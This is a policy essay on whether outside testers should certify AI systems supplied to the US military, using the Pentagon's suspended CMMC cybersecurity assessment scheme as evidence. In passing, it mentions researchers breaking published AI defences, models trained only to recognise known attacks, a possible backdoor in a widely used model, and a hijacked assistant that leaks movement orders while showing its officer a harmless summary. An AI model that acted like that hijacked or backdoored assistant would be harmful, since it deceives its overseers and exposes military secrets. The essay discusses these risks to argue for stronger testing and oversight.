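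Most of the evidence comes from CMMC, because the Pentagon spent years preparing to have outside assessors check its contractors before it suspended the plan in July 2026. CMMC concerns ordinary data security, so only some of its lessons apply to AI.

### Can the military take a supplier's word?

Contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information have had to meet NIST's security requirements since 2017, and for most of that time they reported their own compliance. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that companies were not implementing the requirements consistently, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO. The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in response. The inspector general later reviewed ten research contractors and found all of them in violation, according to *What the CMMC Pause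 Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, by the think tank CSIS.

The review found violations at all ten contractors, which is good evidence that contractors often miss some requirements but weak evidence of how much they miss, since a violation can be small. Suppose a company has a 98 per cent chance of meeting each of the 110 requirements, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all of them is 0.98¹¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Ten such companies would all miss at least one requirement about one time in three.

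Some companies also report scores they have not earned. Besides the Logzone case, *Update on the CMMC Pause*, a blog post by the security firm Hive Systems, lists recent settlements of $4.6 million with MORSE Corp and $875,000 with Georgia Tech Research Corporation. Such cases come to light when somebody checks, so they don't show how many wrong scores are still on file.

With AI, honest error is a bigger worry than dishonesty. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences whose developers had tested their own work and stopped looking for weaknesses too soon. Nothing suggests that those developers lied about their results. A supplier with a contract at stake has even less reason to keep looking.

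Large AI laboratories sometimes publish bad news about themselves, as Anthropic did about its models' break-ins. But the public first learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim, not from OpenAI. The first premise is well supported if it means that an unchecked declaration is weak evidence, rather than that suppliers are generally dishonest.

### Do outsiders find more?

Under CMMC, an outside assessor would have read a company's policies and technical records, interviewed its staff and tested selected safeguards. Those checks are enough to catch a company that falsely claims to log access to its files.

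Finding a weakness in a model takes rarer skills. GAO says a lead CMMC assessor needs, among other things, five years' experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or audit, but someone could have all of that without ever having attacked an AI model. The researchers who broke the twelve defences are leading specialists, and if a law required outside tests of every military model, there would soon be too few people like them to do the work.

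CMMC had trouble finding enough assessors even for conventional checks. The Pentagon had expected roughly 80,000 companies to need outside assessment (Poireault, 2026, *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors*). Certificates last three years, so a steady programme would need about 27,000 assessments a year. In December 2025, the 92 authorised assessment firms had 633 certified assessors in total. Each firm would have had to complete about 290 assessments a year, or more than one every working day. GAO found that the Pentagon had not documented what it would do if there were too few assessors. Officials said they could issue waivers, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the scheme.

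Magna5's *The CMMC Pause is Not a Pass* (2026), a press release from a company that sells security services to contractors, disputes that assessors are in short supply. Magna5 says many assessors had free time for months because contractors weren't ready to be assessed. Both accounts may be right, since a shortage would appear only once enough contractors were ready. In a 2025 survey that Poireault cites, only 1 per cent of contractors felt fully prepared.

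Requiring clearances further reduces the number of usable testers, though the work can be divided. Uncleared specialists could attack a copy of the staff assistant filled with invented reports, and a smaller cleared team could then try the best attacks on the real system. This would miss weaknesses that depend on the content of the secret reports.

Testers can also assess a model better with its weights, but a laboratory has good reason not to hand them over, because each extra copy could be stolen. Testers could instead use the weights in the laboratory's secure rooms. If the laboratory refuses that too, the certificate should record that nobody outside the laboratory tested the model with its weights.

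Another difficulty is that under CMMC the contractor pays the assessor. Suppose ten firms are qualified to test the staff assistant and all are honest, but some search for weaknesses for a day and others for a month. A supplier that is free to choose its assessor can hire the firm that tends to find the least, and the thorough firms will lose business.

The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors for the Pentagon, defends its "private-sector, market-based, industry-led approach" as the opposite of bureaucracy. It has an interest in the scheme's survival, but it enforces a code of conduct and hears appeals. Assessment firms must also pass a government assessment of their own networks, which shows that they can protect a client's files but is little evidence that their verdicts are right. Repeating a few assessments would be a better check. If one in five of a careless firm's passes is wrong,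 government assessors who re-examine ten of them at random have an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake. The military could also choose the tester itself and recover the cost from the supplier.

The Pentagon does not object to private checkers in principle. On 14 September 2026, eleven days after it ordered officials to remove outside cybersecurity assessments from contracts, it issued a memorandum on accounting and audits. Under the memorandum, the department is to accept an independent accounting firm's certification of a contractor's business systems in place of its own review, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's note *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting, Fixed Pricing And Faster*. The accountants would replace a government check, while the CMMC assessors added an outside check where companies had been checking themselves. The department seems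 to have been more concerned with the burden on contractors than with who did the checking.

For AI, the second premise is true of good testers with enough time and access, but may not be true of the testers a supplier would choose.

### Does passing predict security?

The Pentagon suspended CMMC before outside assessment became compulsory, so nobody can compare break-ins at companies that had to pass with those at companies that didn't. Comparing companies that volunteered with the rest would not show whether assessment prevents break-ins, because a company that seeks a certificate early is probably more careful anyway.

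Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, doubts that passing an assessment means much. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she told a conference in September, because an assessment checks only a single moment. She also complained that CMMC ignores production-line machinery, which an attacker might want to stop. Harper (2026) reported her remarks in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*.

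Davies is right that an assessment captures a single moment, but that is no reason to prefer self-assessment. The Department of War's CMMC page now lists the Level 2 requirement as a self-assessment every three years, with an annual statement that the company still complies. The suspension removed the outside assessor but kept the three-year interval. According to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026), the department is using a list of ten basic security standards as a practical benchmark for now. A shorter checklist costs less to follow, but checking against it still captures only a single moment.

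Georgetown's CSET, which published Carroll's study of the ATO process, similarly complains that authorization assessors rarely understand new commercial software, the threats to it, the mission and the paperwork all at once, and that the result is "compliance theater".

Preparing for the test does less harm under CMMC than it would in AI certification. A company that installs access logging only to pass the assessment still has access logging, but a supplier that trains the staff assistant to ignore 1,000 published attacks may have taught it only to recognise those 1,000. Two of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks, and a supplier could have put that result on a certificate.

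Testers can guard against this by keeping their attacks secret and writing new ones for each version. A supplier that fails would then find it harder to dispute the verdict or repair the fault, so the testers would have to show it some of the successful attacks and retire those from later tests.

MeriTalk's *CMMC Pause Divides Cyber Experts on Compliance Future* quotes security specialists who disagreed about whether the Pentagon should adjust its assessments or move towards measuring security outcomes. A behavioural test of a model comes close to measuring an outcome, because it records whether an attack worked. The third premise is therefore stronger when assessors run a competent attack on an AI system than when they check its controls, but only for the version tested and for attackers no more skilled than the testers.

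### What assessment costs

*Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program*, the official rule published in the Federal Register in 2024, aimed to ensure accountability "while minimizing barriers to compliance". The Pentagon estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. According to CSIS, the official estimate for a small company's first outside assessment at Level 2 is about $102,000. Roughly $31,000 of that would go to the assessor, and the rest would cover the company's own preparation, documents and time.

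Those figures leave out the cost of meeting the requirements, because contractors should have met them already. The Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency for small firms, estimates that total costs can reach about $594,000. Washington Technology's *CMMC suspension caught industry off guard, but the reasons did not* (2026) cites a similar SBA figure, $600,000, but presents it as the possible cost of an outside assessment alone. CSIS warns that some critics confuse the total cost with the cost of assessment. The assessor's $31,000 is about 5 per cent of the SBA's total. A company that no longer needs an assessor saves the fee and some paperwork, but it still has to pay for everything else if it obeys the rules.

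The cost can still be severe for a small company. MeriTalk reports that on 18 November Lyndon Lattie told a House subcommittee that his company, SmartCert, had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and make any necessary repairs. SmartCert has five people, so that is nearly $40,000 per person. Even if most of the money would go on overdue security work, a company that small might sensibly give up military contracts.

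Davies said in July that costs and a shortage of assessors were forcing small businesses to opt out of Pentagon contracts, according to MeriTalk's *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms*. She did not say how many had left. Which businesses leave matters more than how many, because some small workshops are the only supplier of a particular part. Mondaq's *The CMMC Pause, Supply Chain Chokepoints, And The Escalating False Claims Act* warns that losing such a supplier could halt production of important munitions.

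Whether an assessment is worth its price depends on what information the company holds. If a $102,000 assessment lowers the chance of a theft by 2 percentage points over three years, it pays for itself when the theft would do more than $5.1 million of harm. The theft of plans for a missile's guidance system would easily do that much harm, but the theft of a bracket's dimensions might not.

### What the Pentagon heard and decided

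The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses when it asked industry about CMMC in July 2026. Davies said more than half of respondents favoured the pause and some reform. This majority is a poor guide to the scheme's merits, because many of them would have had to pay for it.

Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* relays Federal News Network's reporting on internal Pentagon summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from the defence industry. Respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty over which information needed protection. Some also objected to assessors' fees. In an answer that Waldron (2026) submitted for an industry coalition, one healthcare company said that its patient records and military information shared the same systems, and that duplicating equipment to separate them could endanger patients. Much of this burden comes from requirements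 that the suspension left in force.

Lattie told the subcommittee that the Pentagon's reform task force had found the most promising way to reduce the number of companies facing these costs, which was to mark sensitive information more clearly. When officials mark a whole package of drawings as sensitive because one page is, every subcontractor that receives it has to secure its systems. But Allison Giddens, who co-owns a machining company, pointed out that engineering drawings can't always be divided without removing details that a subcontractor needs.

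The task force also outlined other options: more consistent guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security frameworks, new deadlines for fixing some gaps, and a narrower restart of Phase 2. Hive Systems stressed at the end of October that none of these had been approved. By then the Pentagon had written the suspension into its contracting instructions, and the pause was still in force at the November hearing. In July, officials had declined to rule out cancelling CMMC altogether, according to Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*.

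### The case for speed

Delays in certification can also kill people. CSET quotes a former intelligence officer who believed faulty software had caused a number of civilian deaths, and who said repairs for known problems were "sitting on the shelf waiting to go through the ATO process". This is one person's account, but it shows a harm that a cautious official can overlook, because people are more likely to ask who approved a new system that failed than who held up a repair that would have prevented a failure in the old one.

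Hegseth also called delay the greater risk in his January strategy, but Congress told the Pentagon in section 1513 to weigh delay against the security gained.

A rough calculation shows how close the decision can be. Suppose the drone classifier mistakes about one civilian bus a week for a military truck, and an update corrects this. Delaying the update four weeks for outside testing would allow about four more mistakes. Suppose also that one update in ten contains a new fault that would cause 60 such mistakes before anyone noticed, and that the testers always find it. Testing then prevents six mistakes on average and is worth the wait. If only one update in twenty has such a fault, testing prevents three mistakes on average, fewer than the four that the delay allows.

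The argument for speed is stronger when an update repairs a known and harmful fault than when a new model merely adds features. It is also more an argument against slow procedures than against outside testers. Outside evidence could save time if several officials accepted it, because each would have less work to repeat. CSET rejects a proposal by the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory group, to skip compliance checks before authorization, arguing that a financial penalty can't undo the harm if an unassessed system exposes sensitive data.

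### A few laboratories instead of 80,000 contractors

Several of CMMC's problems would be smaller for the most capable AI models. The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements to put AI on classified networks involved eight companies, most of which could easily pay $5 million for a thorough evaluation. If 500 headquarters used the model, the evaluation would cost $10,000 per headquarters, about a third of what a small contractor would have paid its CMMC assessor. A few skilled teams could examine every model, although they would have to examine each new version as well.

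Having so few suppliers also makes some problems worse. An assessor who wrongly passes a machine shop may let an enemy steal the drawings for one part, but if testers miss a backdoor in a model used by 500 headquarters, the enemy can use it against all of them. The military might be able to replace one machine shop in a hundred, but it has less bargaining power with a laboratory that earns most of its money from civilians. The laboratory could refuse intrusive tests, and losing it would remove a large share of the available models.

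The maker of the drone classifier has the same cash problem as SmartCert and also faces expensive field trials. CSIS suggests loans or grants to help small contractors with certification costs, and the military could pay for trials of small companies' models in the same way.

The task force's finding about marking applies to AI almost unchanged. A supplier can't work out what an assessment would cover until it knows whether its weights, adapters, logs and test results count as protected. If officials leave this vague, cautious companies will pay to protect everything and careless ones will protect too little.

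### Alternatives to outside certification

The military could seek the same assurance in other ways. The table applies the four premises to five of them.

| Alternative | Can the military rely less on the supplier's word? | Does it find what the supplier missed? | Does it predict security in use? | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for false statements | Partly, because lying becomes riskier | No | No | Low until a case goes to court |
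| Government testing laboratories | Yes | Yes, with skilled staff and access | For the version and attacks tested | Public money and possible queues |
| Incident reporting | Partly, because suppliers write the reports | Only after something goes wrong | It can show whether earlier tests did | Low |
| Shared secure environments | Yes, for the storage of data and weights | Not for the model's behaviour | For theft from the supplier's own network | Moderate, shared among users |
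| Strict assessment of high-consequence systems only | Yes, for those systems | Yes, for those systems | For the version and attacks tested | High per system, but for few systems |

Liability rests mainly on the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. A contractor can be liable even if no break-in occurs. Deterrence depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a company avoids the SBA's $594,000 in costs by inventing its score, and has a one in ten chance of a settlement like Logzone's $500,000. Its expected penalty is $50,000. Legal fees and lost contracts would raise that, but probably not to the $594,000 it saved. Liability is weaker still against honest mistakes, because a supplier that searched properly for a backdoor and missed it has not knowingly made a false claim.

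Government laboratories prevent suppliers from choosing lenient testers, and their staff can hold clearances. Britain's AI Security Institute has obtained a model before its release and found behaviour that was not apparent from the developer's own figures. But government testers may also feel pressure to pass a model if the office that wants it within 30 days runs their laboratory. They should report to someone outside that office, as CAISI's testers do, because CAISI is part of NIST rather than the Pentagon.

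Incident reporting costs little, and contractors already have to report certain break-ins. The Banks–Gillibrand bill would extend reporting to dangerous behaviour by models. Officials could then compare incidents at assessed and unassessed suppliers, which could supply the evidence that the third premise lacks. But the reports would not cover attacks that nobody noticed. When the hijacked assistant sent out the movement orders, for example, the officer saw only a sensible summary and had nothing to report.

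At the November hearing, Lattie and another witness proposed a shared secure environment, in which suppliers work on protected information inside a common online system instead of each building their own. PreVeil, which sells secure storage and email to contractors, wants the government to certify such services once, centrally, rather than separately for each customer. The economics are sound, though the change would also suit PreVeil's business. The drone classifier's maker could train its model in the shared system and never keep the pictures or weights on its office servers. Some information would still have to leave the system. Giddens noted that a workshop needs printed drawings beside its machines, and the classifier's weights eventually have to be loaded onto a drone. An attacker who broke into the shared system would also gain access to many companies' secrets at once.

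The remaining option is to reserve compulsory outside assessment for systems whose failure would do the most harm. This meets the objections about cost and scarce testers better than a universal rule, and the task force's idea of a narrower restart is consistent with it. Choosing those systems is difficult. A ranking by capability or contract value might exempt the drone classifier, so officials should instead ask what harm an enemy could do by controlling the system and whether anyone could stop it in time.

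By that measure, the assistant that summarises mechanics' reports could rely on the supplier's own tests, backed by liability and occasional government checks. Outside testers, preferably from a government laboratory or a firm chosen by the military, should attack the assistant that reads captured papers and requests drone flights before it goes into service. They should also test the classifier this way once anyone uses its labels to decide what to shoot at.
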